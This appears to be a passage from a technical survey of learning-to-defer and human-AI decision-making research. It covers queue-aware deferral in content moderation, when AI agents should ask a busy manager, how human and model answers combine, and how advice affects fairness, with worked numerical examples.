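On a large social platform, those other questions are the main problem. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer a month. In their model, a new post may arrive in each period. The platform decides whether to keep or remove it, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post the reviewers should take next. The state of the system consists of the queue of waiting posts, sorted by type, and the results of past reviews.

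The platform's initial decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post. A harmful post left up adds to the loss in every period of its lifetime, and so does a harmless post that the platform has taken down. The objective is to minimise total loss, so a correct review is worth less the later it comes.

Let r be the expected loss per period if the platform decides without a reviewer, and ℓ the number of periods for which people view the post. When r is known, the proposed rule sends a post for review if

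β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, multiplied by β, which is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. The right side is the price of a review, which rises as the queue grows. With four types of post that all last 100 periods, β is 1/20. The platform then sends a post for review only if at most four posts of its type are waiting when r is 0.8, or at most one when r is 0.2.

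The loss r depends on the stakes as well as the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose half the posts of one type are slightly harmful and half slightly useful, by 0.1 per period each. The classifier can only guess, but a guess loses just 0.05 on average. Now suppose 10% of the posts of another type do harm of 5 and the rest have a value of 1. The platform should keep these posts, and it will be right 90% of the time, but its expected loss is 0.5. Reviewers' time is therefore worth ten times as much on the second type, even though the classifier is more confident about it.

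Lykouris and Weng measure regret, the average extra loss per period compared with a benchmark that has the same review capacity but whose reviews happen without any wait. For a fixed number of types, the rule's regret grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime, and they prove that no deterministic policy with unchanging rules can guarantee slower growth. If a policy ignores the queue, its regret can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime. For example, suppose one post arrives in every period and the reviewers have a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period. Sending them nothing leaves them idle, while sending them everything makes the queue grow by about one post every two periods, until most reviews come too late to matter.

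A review also provides a label from which the classifier can learn. In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The platform starts with no data on videos, which have much shorter lifetimes than text posts. A rule that considers only the current post always sends reviewers text posts, so the platform never learns that most videos are harmful and leaves them all up. The solution is a separate queue that holds one post at a time, of a type the platform can't yet classify with confidence. Reviewers take that post before any other.

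### A deferral charge that rises with the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model whose uncertain answers go to human experts. The state is the number of queries waiting and the model's confidence level. In the experiments, the model answers each question twenty times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The system either gives the user the model's answer or defers the query. It minimises the sum of a holding cost for each waiting query in each period, a fee for each deferral, and a cost for each wrong answer that reaches a user.

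The best policy defers when

cost of an error × (1 − model's accuracy at this confidence level) > M(b)

where M(b) is the marginal cost of a deferral when b queries are waiting. It includes the fee and the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue longer. Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives Chow's rule, with a charge that depends on the backlog and the time remaining instead of a constant c.

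The experiments set the cost of an error at 1, the fee at 0.25 and the holding cost at 0.03, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a query in each period. In the last period, M(b) has a simple formula:

M(b) = 0.25 + (0.03 / 0.35) × (b + 1 − 0.35)

With an empty queue, the charge is 0.31, so the system defers if the model's accuracy is below 69%. This threshold falls to 44% with three queries waiting and 9% with seven. It is never above 69% in earlier periods, when a deferral can also interfere with later ones.

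The model's accuracy is unknown at the start, and the system gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the query and an expert finishes reviewing it. If a few lucky answers make the model look accurate, the system may stop deferring and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises towards the observed rate as reviews accumulate. With K confidence levels and T periods, the total loss exceeds that of the best policy with known accuracies by at most about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average excess per period shrinks towards zero as T grows. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

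Their tests used real model outputs, with the data sets' answer keys in place of experts. On medical examination questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all twenty of its answers to a question agreed. On these questions, a policy that treated the share of answers that agreed as the model's accuracy had at least 20 times the regret of the best learning method. Tracking the queue made little difference when experts answered immediately but a large difference when they were slower.

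### Several agents and one person

Asking a question wastes less time if the asker has other work to do while waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager who has assigned several purchases to separate AI agents. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The requirement may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. Each agent may also have work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices.

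In each period, an agent can search the records, do one unit of other work or wait. A central controller makes these choices for all the agents, and also decides which questions to submit and which one the manager should answer. The manager is available with a fixed probability in each period and answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching after asking a question, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The state of each task consists of the amount of work left, the number of failed searches, and whether its requirement is unresolved, awaiting an answer or resolved.

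The controller minimises the expected total of four costs:

- a delay cost for every period in which a task is unfinished
- a search cost for every search
- an interruption cost for every question submitted
- an answering cost for every question the manager answers.

A withdrawn question saves the answering cost but not the interruption cost.

Every failed search is evidence that the records don't contain the answer. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

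q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure, the chance of success on the next search falls to 0.15/0.70, or 0.21. After the second, third and fourth failures, it falls to 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04.

For a single agent that has asked its question and has no other work, another search is worthwhile while the manager is unavailable if

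q(k) × (answering cost + delay cost / probability that the manager is available) > search cost

The bracket is what a successful search would save, including the average wait for the manager. Suppose the answering and delay costs are 1, the manager is available half the time and a search costs 0.1. The bracket is then 3, and the agent should stop searching after five failures. The interruption cost affects only the initial decision to ask. If that cost is 1.5, the agent should ask immediately, but if it is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

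Having other work can make it better for an agent to ask for help sooner. In one example, an agent can ask its manager a question or first search records that have a 50% chance of containing the answer. A single search reveals whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the manager half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, because the manager may answer while the agent works, whereas a search would delay the work. This raises the chance that the manager has to answer to 75%. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge whether agents are wasting someone's attention.

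### Why tasks can't be ranked separately

Wang and colleagues prove that no scoring rule is always optimal for sharing the manager's time if it scores each task only on its own urgency and chance of a successful search. Under such a rule, the manager answers the question with the highest score. Their example has three tasks with no other work and a manager who is always available. Task A has a delay cost of 4 and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance, and task C has a delay cost of 0.5 and no chance. One search finds any answer that is there. A search costs 0.01, and a question costs 0.05 to submit and 0.05 to answer.

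| Tasks | Expected cost if the manager answers A first | Expected cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With all three tasks, the first period costs 5.61 whether the manager answers A or B first: 5.50 for delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for a search by the other agent. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that only C remains, which adds 0.60. Otherwise A and C both need the manager, which adds 5.20, so the expected total is 7.36. If the manager answers A while B's agent searches, there is a 90% chance that B and C both need the manager, which adds 2.20, and the expected total is 7.65.

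A is more urgent than B, so the manager should answer A first when only those two are waiting. When C is also waiting, the manager should let A's agent search, because the search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C. A score based on each task alone can't reverse the order of A and B when C arrives.

### Pricing pairs of tasks

The controller could find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the finished tasks and computes the lowest expected cost from every state. But the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the manager. The price of sharing is

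price for a pair = cost when they share the manager − cost of each with a manager of its own

Their Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the cost of any state by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. If neither task in a pair has any other work or any chance of a successful search, the pair's price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by the probability that the manager is available. For delay costs of 4 and 1 and a manager who is available half the time, the price is 2, because the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average.

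The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are unresolved. When more are unresolved and no remaining search can succeed, the policy's expected cost is at most twice the lowest possible. This guarantee doesn't cover cases where searching is still useful, which are the ones that distinguish the model from an ordinary queue. A bound for those cases can be calculated for a particular set of tasks, but this takes about as much work as solving the whole problem exactly.

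In simulations, the policy did much better than its guarantee. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes from weighing the costs of each task correctly, not from pricing shared attention. A policy that did the first but ignored the sharing was only 1.24% above the optimum. The pairwise prices mattered more as the manager became busier, and their average saving over that policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. But when the controller underestimated the manager's availability by 0.2, the policy that ignored sharing did slightly better on average.

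Wang and colleagues also had language model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the manager. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with a policy that ignored the sharing. That average is imprecise because there were only ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27.2%, but it is close to the 9.4% saving the model had predicted. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same.

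### Realistic waiting, perfect answers

These models include the backlog, the person's availability and the value of a timely answer, none of which appears in the usual theory of learning to defer. They still simplify time. For example, Wang and colleagues note that people often check in for a while and answer several questions together, but their model assumes that the manager's availability in one period is independent of availability in the next.

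The models are much less realistic about human error. Lykouris and Weng, Saketos and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all assume that the person always answers correctly, no matter how long the queue is or how tired they are. This amounts to setting a(x) = 1 for every case in the optimal deferral rule.

Changing this assumption can change the decision. If experts make mistakes, the system should defer only when their advantage over the model exceeds the charge, which now depends on the backlog:

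a(x) − p(x) > M(b) / cost of an error

In the last period of the language model example, if experts are right 90% of the time, the threshold for an empty queue falls from 69% to 59%. With seven queries waiting, the system should never defer. This calculation assumes the experts' accuracy doesn't depend on the backlog. If they make more mistakes when they are busy, M(b) would also have to include the extra errors that each deferral causes on other cases.

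Experts' mistakes would also distort what the system learns. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A system that treats the expert's answers as correct would estimate the model's accuracy at 74%, and so defer more often than it should. In content moderation, the classifier would learn any misunderstanding that reviewers share about a type of post.

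Lykouris and Weng leave open how to schedule reviewers with different, imperfect skills. In the purchasing model, a manager who gives the wrong delivery time still resolves the requirement. The agent finishes the purchase, and none of the four costs goes up.

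## Theory: people who take advice, answer questions or keep the final say

In most of the models so far, the system adopts the person's answer unchanged whenever it defers a case. Many working systems instead combine the person's answer with their own. A doctor's answer may be an input to the model's prediction, or the doctor may consider the model's prediction when making a decision. The accuracy of the pair then depends on how accurate each is alone, what information each has that the other lacks, and how the doctor reacts to advice.

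### The person's answer as information

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no deferral rule helps. In a medical version, a patient has one of four equally common diseases. The model's only input is the vital signs, and the doctor uses only the patient's history.

| | Clear history | Troubled history |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vital signs | Disease A | Disease C |
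| Abnormal vital signs | Disease B | Disease D |

The vital signs narrow the diagnosis to one row, and the history narrows it to one column. If the model and the doctor each pick at random from their two remaining diseases, each is right half the time, whatever the vital signs, so every rule for choosing between the model's answer and the doctor's gives 50% accuracy. But a row and a column together identify a single disease, so a model that also received the history would always be right.

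The 50% limit depends on the doctor guessing at random. If she instead always diagnosed disease A after a clear history and disease C otherwise, she would be right about every patient with normal vital signs and wrong about all the others. A rejector could then send her the patients with normal vital signs, leave the rest to the model's guesses, and reach 75%. The example also assumes that she ignores the vital signs. If she read them, she would never err, and the system could defer every case to her.

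Learning to ask, a method proposed by Pugnana and colleagues, trains two classifiers. The standard one uses the facts x, and the enriched one also uses h, the person's input, which can be a diagnosis, a finding or a degree of certainty. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the enriched classifier just repeats the person's diagnosis. If the number of questions is limited, the best rule works like the one for a deferral budget but ranks cases by how much the person's input would reduce the expected loss.

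In tests on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians, the benefit of asking over deferring depended heavily on the form of the input. Asking was no more accurate than deferring when a simulated doctor supplied only a verdict of healthy or not. It beat deferral by up to about 5% when the enriched classifier received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, but even then the system outperformed both the simulated doctor and the model only when it asked about at least 95% of the images. The comparison also favours asking, because those shares pool several physicians' opinions, while the deferral system received one simulated opinion.

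The method assumes that h depends only on the case and that being asked doesn't change it. A hospital could estimate how h depends on the case from past records, but only if they contain the kind of input the system will later request. A classifier trained on records of diagnoses alone, for example, can't learn how to use a doctor's degree of certainty. Pugnana and colleagues leave open how a system should decide which question to ask about a particular case.

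### Correcting the answer, or informing the person first

An answer that is reliably wrong can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the example of a forecaster who tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, and the errors around that average have a variance of 1. The forecaster's mean squared error is then 3² + 1 = 10, while the model's is 4. Subtracting 3 degrees from every forecast reduces the forecaster's error to 1. If a forecast costs 1 to buy, the error plus the price is 11 without the correction and 2 with it. A system should therefore always consult this forecaster if it corrects the forecasts, but not if it uses them unchanged.

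The system has to learn the correction from the answers it buys. While the correction is still poor, a useful expert can seem not worth asking, and if the system stops asking, it can't learn that the expert is useful. The paper's algorithm therefore favours experts whose error after correction is still uncertain. Its correction is a cubic function of the gap between the expert's answer and the model's, and the algorithm fixes that function before it sees the answer. Over T rounds, the algorithm's excess cost grows at most in proportion to √T log(T + 1), provided that the formulas for corrections and errors fit.

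That guarantee also requires that the true outcome become known after every round and that requesting an answer change neither the answer nor the outcome. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A doctor's estimate of a patient's risk may meet neither, since the outcome can take years to appear, and a doctor who notices that the system always lowers her estimates may start to raise them.

The system can also choose what the expert sees before answering, as in the work of Montreuil and colleagues on expert-conditional advice. Suppose that on a certain type of case Dr Adams errs 10% of the time without a blood test and 9% with one, while Dr Brown errs 14% of the time without the test and 4% with it. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and the test as a loss of 0.03, Dr Adams's expected loss is 0.10 without the test and 0.12 with it, and Dr Brown's is 0.14 without it and 0.07 with it. The best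 choice is Dr Brown with the test. A system that picked the doctor before considering the test would choose Dr Adams and order no test. In general, the system should find the option with the lowest expected loss for each expert, including no extra information, and then compare the experts.

This model treats each expert's answer as a fixed function of the information they receive. Estimating that function requires records of the same expert's answers with and without each source of information. Montreuil and colleagues make this easier by estimating an expert's error rate separately for cases that a reference expert gets right without help and cases that the reference expert gets wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert errs on 20% of cases, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. They also assume that, once the system has obtained a source, it can observe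 how every expert would answer with it. That is easy when the experts are programs, but a doctor can't forget an earlier reading of the same scan, so a hospital would have to vary the information across comparable scans or doctors.

### A person who accepts the advice or solves the case

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person makes every final decision after seeing the model's recommendation and its confidence. She either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct decision adds 1 to the utility, an error subtracts β, and solving the case herself subtracts λ for her time and effort.

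| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

If the model's confidence is p and the person's own accuracy is a, the expected utility is p − (1 − p)β for accepting and a − (1 − a)β − λ for solving. She should therefore accept when

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who never errs, this is Chow's rule with c = λ / (1 + β). But the person now applies the rule, so the designer can influence the division of work only by changing the model.

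The team's expected utility on a case is

(1 + β) × (model's probability for the correct label) − β, if she accepts

(1 + β) × a − β − λ, if she solves it

The second line doesn't contain the model, so the model's accuracy on cases the person will solve anyway doesn't help the team. A designer can give up that accuracy for better answers on other cases.

Suppose a person who never makes mistakes receives 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. She accepts a recommendation when the model's confidence is at least 75%. In this invented comparison, each model's confidence matches its accuracy on each kind of case.

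| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy cases | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Right on hard cases | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the team | 95% | 99% |
| Average utility of the team | 0.65 | 0.73 |

With either model, she accepts the recommendations on easy cases and solves the hard ones herself, so she does the same amount of work. Model 2 is the better teammate because it performs better on the cases where she relies on it. Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training for the same reason. But the ranking depends on her following the rule. If she accepted every recommendation, average utility would be 0.60 with Model 1 and 0.48 with Model 2.

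Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility directly. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the utility of the team's actual decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real data sets, which covered credit (two sets), reoffending and deaths in hospital, actual utility fell for both types of classifier tested. On one of the credit sets and on reoffending it fell to 0.500, the utility a person who never errs gets by solving every case herself. The classifiers' confidence had apparently become too low for anyone to accept their advice.

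One reason is that the training objective scores an accepted answer by the probability the model gave to the correct label, not by whether the answer was right. An exhaustive search over linear classifiers with only two inputs found some with higher actual utility for predicting reoffending and hospital deaths, but the gains were below 0.01. The experiments therefore support the principle much more strongly than the training method.

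The person in this model is equally accurate on every case, believes the stated confidence and maximises expected utility. A designer can estimate the person's accuracy from cases she decided alone, and can test the accept-or-solve rule by recording which recommendations she accepts at each level of confidence. The cost λ is harder to estimate, because somebody has to assign a value to her effort.

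### When contradicting the model is costly

A recommendation may also change what the person wants to avoid. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who fears the consequences of releasing a defendant against a tool's advice. Let c₁ be the cost of detaining somebody who would have caused no harm, and c₂ the cost of releasing somebody who then commits a crime or misses a hearing. A judge who cares only about these costs releases a defendant when

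probability of harm ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the tool recommends detention, a harmful release also brings the judge a personal cost Δ, perhaps an audit or bad publicity. The threshold falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

When c₁ and c₂ are both 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold for detention falls from 50% to 25%, so the judge detains some people she would otherwise have released on the same evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, produces the same pattern without an audit if the judge measures gains and losses relative to the recommendation.

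In the paper's main example, the judge and the tool each receive a private number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The defendant will cause harm exactly when the two numbers sum to at least 1. The tool recommends detention when its own number is above one half, and the judge knows this rule. If each type of error carries a loss of 1, the judge's error rates are as follows.

| Situation | Errors |
|---|---|
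| No recommendation | 25.0% |
| Recommendation, Δ = 0 | 12.5% |
| Recommendation, Δ = 2 | 14.1% |
| Recommendation, very large Δ | 18.8% |

Here even a badly distorted judge does better with advice than without it, because the advice is informative. Weak advice can make decisions worse overall. Suppose a judge can sort defendants into two equal groups with risks of 20% and 80%, so her error rate is 20%. A worthless tool then recommends detention for a random half of each group. If Δ is 4, her threshold for detaining those defendants is a risk of one-sixth, so she detains all of them. Half of those detentions are mistakes, and her overall error rate rises to 35%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible recommendation policy is worse than giving no advice.

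They suggest that, when Δ is small and some regularity assumptions hold, the tool should recommend detention less often than it would to a judge who felt no pressure. They also suggest that it could give a neutral response when it is unsure. If neutral responses carry no penalty, some policy does at least as well as either the judge or the tool alone. The same reasoning can justify withholding a risk score near the middle of the range, even though this removes information.

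The designer has to know Δ to find the best policy. The designer can't estimate it from ordinary records, because a judge who follows a recommendation may have believed it or been afraid to contradict it. An experiment could separate these two reasons by showing judges a risk score in every case and adding an explicit recommendation, derived from that score, in a random half. The recommendation would add pressure but no information. The experiment would not measure any pressure that comes from the score itself.

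Learning by trial and error how to advise someone can be very slow. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) consider a person who has side information and whose response to advice never changes. The machine has N candidate ways of giving advice. After each case it observes the outcome of its own advice, but not what the person would have done with different advice. In the worst case, its total regret over T cases is at least proportional to √(TN), so doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of cases needed to reach the same average regret. If the machine had access to all the person's information and to how the person decided, regret would depend on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Learning at a practical speed therefore depends on assuming some structure in the person's response,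 such as the thresholds of McLaughlin and Spiess.

### When the pair can beat both its members

Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, derive conditions for it by assuming that the pair's loss on each type of case depends only on the person's and the model's losses on that type, and that it lies between the two. The pair's loss is therefore a weighted average of the two losses, where the weight w on the person describes her influence on the final decision.

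In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease, and the loss is measured in grades. In all three versions, the two types of case are equally common, and the average loss is 0.75 for the doctor alone and 0.50 for the model alone.

| Version | Type of case | Doctor's loss | Model's loss | Weight on doctor | Pair's loss | Pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
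| 1 | Second | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | |
| 2 | First | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Second | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 | |
| 3 | First | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Second | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 | |

In version 1, the doctor relies on her own judgment where she is worse than the model, and the pair does worse than either member alone. In version 2, she relies on her own judgment mostly where she is better, but the model alone still does better than the pair. Version 3 keeps the weights of version 2 but increases the differences between doctor and model, and the pair does better than either alone.

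A short calculation explains the pattern. If the model's loss on type i is aᵢ, the doctor's is hᵢ and the share of cases is pᵢ, then

pair's loss = model's average loss − Σ pᵢ wᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)

When the model is better than the doctor on average, complementarity requires the sum to be positive. The sum is 0.05 in version 3 and −0.025 in version 2. If the doctor's weight is the same on every type, the sum is that weight times the difference between the averages, so it can't be positive. It also can't be positive if the model is at least as good as the doctor on every type, because no term is then positive. Complementarity is still possible when both find the same type of case harder, as long as the doctor's relative advantage varies enough between types.

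The same reasoning shows that complementarity leaves at least one type of patient no better off than with the doctor alone. If the pair did better than the unaided doctor on every type, the model would also have to be better than the doctor on every type, and the pair then couldn't beat the model. In version 3, the loss on the second type rises from 0.35 to 0.46, but complementarity doesn't require this harm. If the doctor ignored the model completely on the second type, the loss there would stay at 0.35 and the pair would still beat both the doctor and the model alone.

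Donahue and colleagues also measure the gap in loss between the types with the highest and lowest losses. In one example, the person and model together have a lower average loss than either alone, but their gap is slightly over 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the model. The pair's gap can be larger than both members' gaps only if the same member does better on both the type where the pair's loss is highest and the type where it is lowest.

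These limits come from the assumption that the pair can't beat both members on any single type of case. The example with four diseases violates this assumption. The doctor and the model each err half the time on every type of patient, but combining their information removes every error, so everyone gains. The results of Donahue and colleagues apply to a doctor who chooses or compromises between two answers, but not to one whose information complements the model's.

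A hospital can estimate the separate losses of the doctor and the model from cases that each decided alone, but not the weights, because they describe what the doctor does after seeing the model's advice.

### No combination rule is safe without joint data

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that combine calibrated probabilities from parties such as a person and a model to answer yes-or-no questions. They prove that if a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the setting, it must essentially always follow the same party. The only exception is when another party is completely certain. Two natural rules, averaging the probabilities and following the more confident party, can therefore be less accurate than both the person and the model.

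The following invented set of 180 scans uses their method of proof.

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ill | 67% | 25% | Healthy |
| 10 | Healthy | 67% | 0% | Healthy |
| 60 | Healthy | 0% | 25% | Healthy |
| 20 | Ill | 25% | 67% | Healthy |
| 10 | Healthy | 0% | 67% | Healthy |
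| 60 | Healthy | 25% | 0% | Healthy |

Both parties are calibrated. The radiologist gives 30 scans a 67% probability of illness and 80 scans a 25% probability, and 20 scans in each group show illness. Each party alone makes 30 errors. Following the more confident party gives 40 errors, because it misses every ill patient. Averaging the probabilities also gives 40.

The proof builds such a set for any rule that sometimes overrules each party. It finds a combination of probabilities at which the rule overrules the radiologist, and makes the rule's answer wrong there. It then adds other cases so that both parties stay calibrated and the rule is no more accurate than the model and less accurate than the radiologist. Exchanging the roles of the model and the radiologist gives a second set. On a mixture of the two sets, the rule is less accurate than both parties.

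In this example, a rule learned from records of both parties' answers to the same scans would make no errors, because the patient is ill whenever one party gives 67% and the other gives 25%. Calibration can't reveal this pattern because it describes each party separately. However, a calibrated probability of 0% or 100% is safe to follow without such records, since nothing the other party knows can change it. If the radiologist decides every case except those where the model's probability is 0%, the errors fall from 30 to 20.

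The theorem concerns the worst case, so averaging may still work well on a particular task. It doesn't apply if the parties' errors are known to be independent, or if the designers have learned the joint distribution of the parties' answers and the truth, as learning to defer tries to do. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two labels, and with measures other than the error count. Under squared error, averaging is never worse than the worst party. The theorem also assumes that the person gives calibrated probabilities, which is generous. A hospital could check this assumption by recording a radiologist's stated probabilities and comparing them with the outcomes.

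### Fair advice that people follow selectively

A model whose recommendations are fair can make a person's decisions less fair. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, show how this happens when people follow the advice more for some groups than for others. Their main measure of fairness is equality of opportunity, one half of equalised odds. In lending, equality of opportunity requires applicants who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in every group.

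Suppose a loan officer approves 50% of such applicants in one group and 70% in another, a gap of 20 percentage points. The table shows the gap after the officer receives advice from a model that approves equal shares of both groups.

| Groups for which the officer follows the advice | Model approves 80% | Model approves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Disadvantaged group only | 10 | 10 |
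| Advantaged group only | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Each model is perfectly fair on its own. But if the officer follows the more lenient one only for the advantaged group, the gap grows to 30 points. The stricter model can't widen the gap, whichever group the officer follows it for, because its rate lies between the officer's own rates for the two groups.

Ge and colleagues prove that advice is safe against every pattern of compliance exactly when it meets three conditions. For each type of applicant, it must recommend approving the disadvantaged group at least as often as the officer does, and the advantaged group at most as often. The gap under the advice must also be no larger than the gap under the officer's own decisions. If the advice broke either of the first two conditions for some type of applicant, an officer who followed it only for that type could widen the gap. If it meets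 both, each piece of advice the officer follows moves the groups' rates in the direction that narrows the original gap. The third condition prevents the change from overshooting and creating a larger gap in the opposite direction.

This protection limits accuracy. Safe advice can never be to approve more applicants from the advantaged group, even those the officer wrongly refuses. If she already treats the groups equally, the only safe advice is to repeat her own decisions. In some settings, no advice can be safe, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the officer. This can happen when her decisions are unequal and already close to the most accurate possible. Ge and colleagues conclude that a designer may do better to drop the requirement that the model be fair in isolation.

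The approach requires an estimate of how the officer decides without advice, which can come from earlier records. It doesn't need to predict which advice she will follow, which nobody can learn before she starts receiving it. But if the estimated approval rates without advice are off by up to 2 percentage points, the final gap could exceed the original one by up to 8 points.

Ge and colleagues used Virginia sentencing records to model how each of 170 judges decided without advice and how they complied with it, then simulated the effects of different tools. Advice chosen only for accuracy made decisions less fair for 54% of the judges. Advice that was fair in isolation made decisions less fair for 14% and less accurate for 27%. With the safe advice, fairness got worse for only two judges, and by a negligible amount. These results assume that the judges would have followed the new tools in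 the same pattern as the real one. The theoretical guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but it requires each judge to follow the advice, ignore it or settle somewhere in between. It doesn't cover a judge who reacts against a lenient recommendation by becoming harsher than she would have been without it.

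## Simulated decision-makers: effects on accuracy and fairness

To test whether a rejector can work around a biased decision-maker, researchers need that person's decision on every case, including those the model would normally decide itself. Working systems rarely record all of these decisions. In a simulation, researchers can generate them all, build in a bias of known size, and check whether the system detects it.

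### Three simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues used two data sets, COMPAS and Heritage Health. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica published, describes defendants by age, sex, charges and criminal record. Heritage Health contains patients' insurance claims, laboratory tests and prescriptions. The model uses these to predict the Charlson Index, which measures a patient's other illnesses and is related to the chance of dying in the next several years.

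The simulated decision-maker was a second neural network that received one fact the model did not.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for training and testing | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Outcome to predict | Reoffending | Charlson Index above zero |
| Groups compared for fairness | Black and other defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
| Decision-maker's extra fact | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | Main diagnosis |
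| Model's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Accurate decision-maker's error rate | 24% | 16% |

The extra fact on COMPAS is whether the defendant reoffended violently. Anyone who did has reoffended, so the simulated decision-maker has the right answer for all of these defendants. A judge at a bail hearing can't know this because it hasn't happened yet. The five-point advantage therefore doesn't measure how much information judges have that a model lacks. The extra fact on Heritage Health is more realistic, since a doctor would usually know the diagnosis.

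Madras and colleagues created three versions of the decision-maker. The accurate one minimised errors and ignored fairness. For the highly biased one, they gave the fairness penalty a negative weight, so that training rewarded departures from equalised odds. For the inconsistent one, they reversed each answer with 30% probability in one subgroup (defendants below the average age on COMPAS, men on Heritage Health). A decision-maker who was correct for 76% of younger defendants would be correct for only about 60% after the reversals (0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 24%). The reversals made the inconsistent decision-maker less accurate overall than the model.

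### How the systems adapted

With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the reject option. Most of the gain was in fairness, and it was largest for systems that deferred often. The decision-maker was already accurate, so the model helped mainly by offsetting the unfairness.

With the highly biased decision-maker, the deferring systems deferred fewer cases overall, often under 20%, and deferred at different rates for black defendants and others, while systems with the reject option showed neither change.

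Results were clearest with the inconsistent decision-maker. The best deferring systems were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the model. These systems deferred more cases from the subgroup on which the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the other. Their accuracy improved over roughly the first 40% of deferrals, whereas under the reject option the first 10% helped little more than the last 10%.

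A reviewer of the paper by Madras and colleagues objected that comparing learning to defer with the reject option wasn't quite fair, because only learning to defer had access to the decision-maker's answers during training. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the advantage of learning to defer came from this data on the decision-maker's errors. When Madras and colleagues trained the deferring system with an oracle and then paired it with the usual decision-maker, its results were almost identical to those of the reject option.

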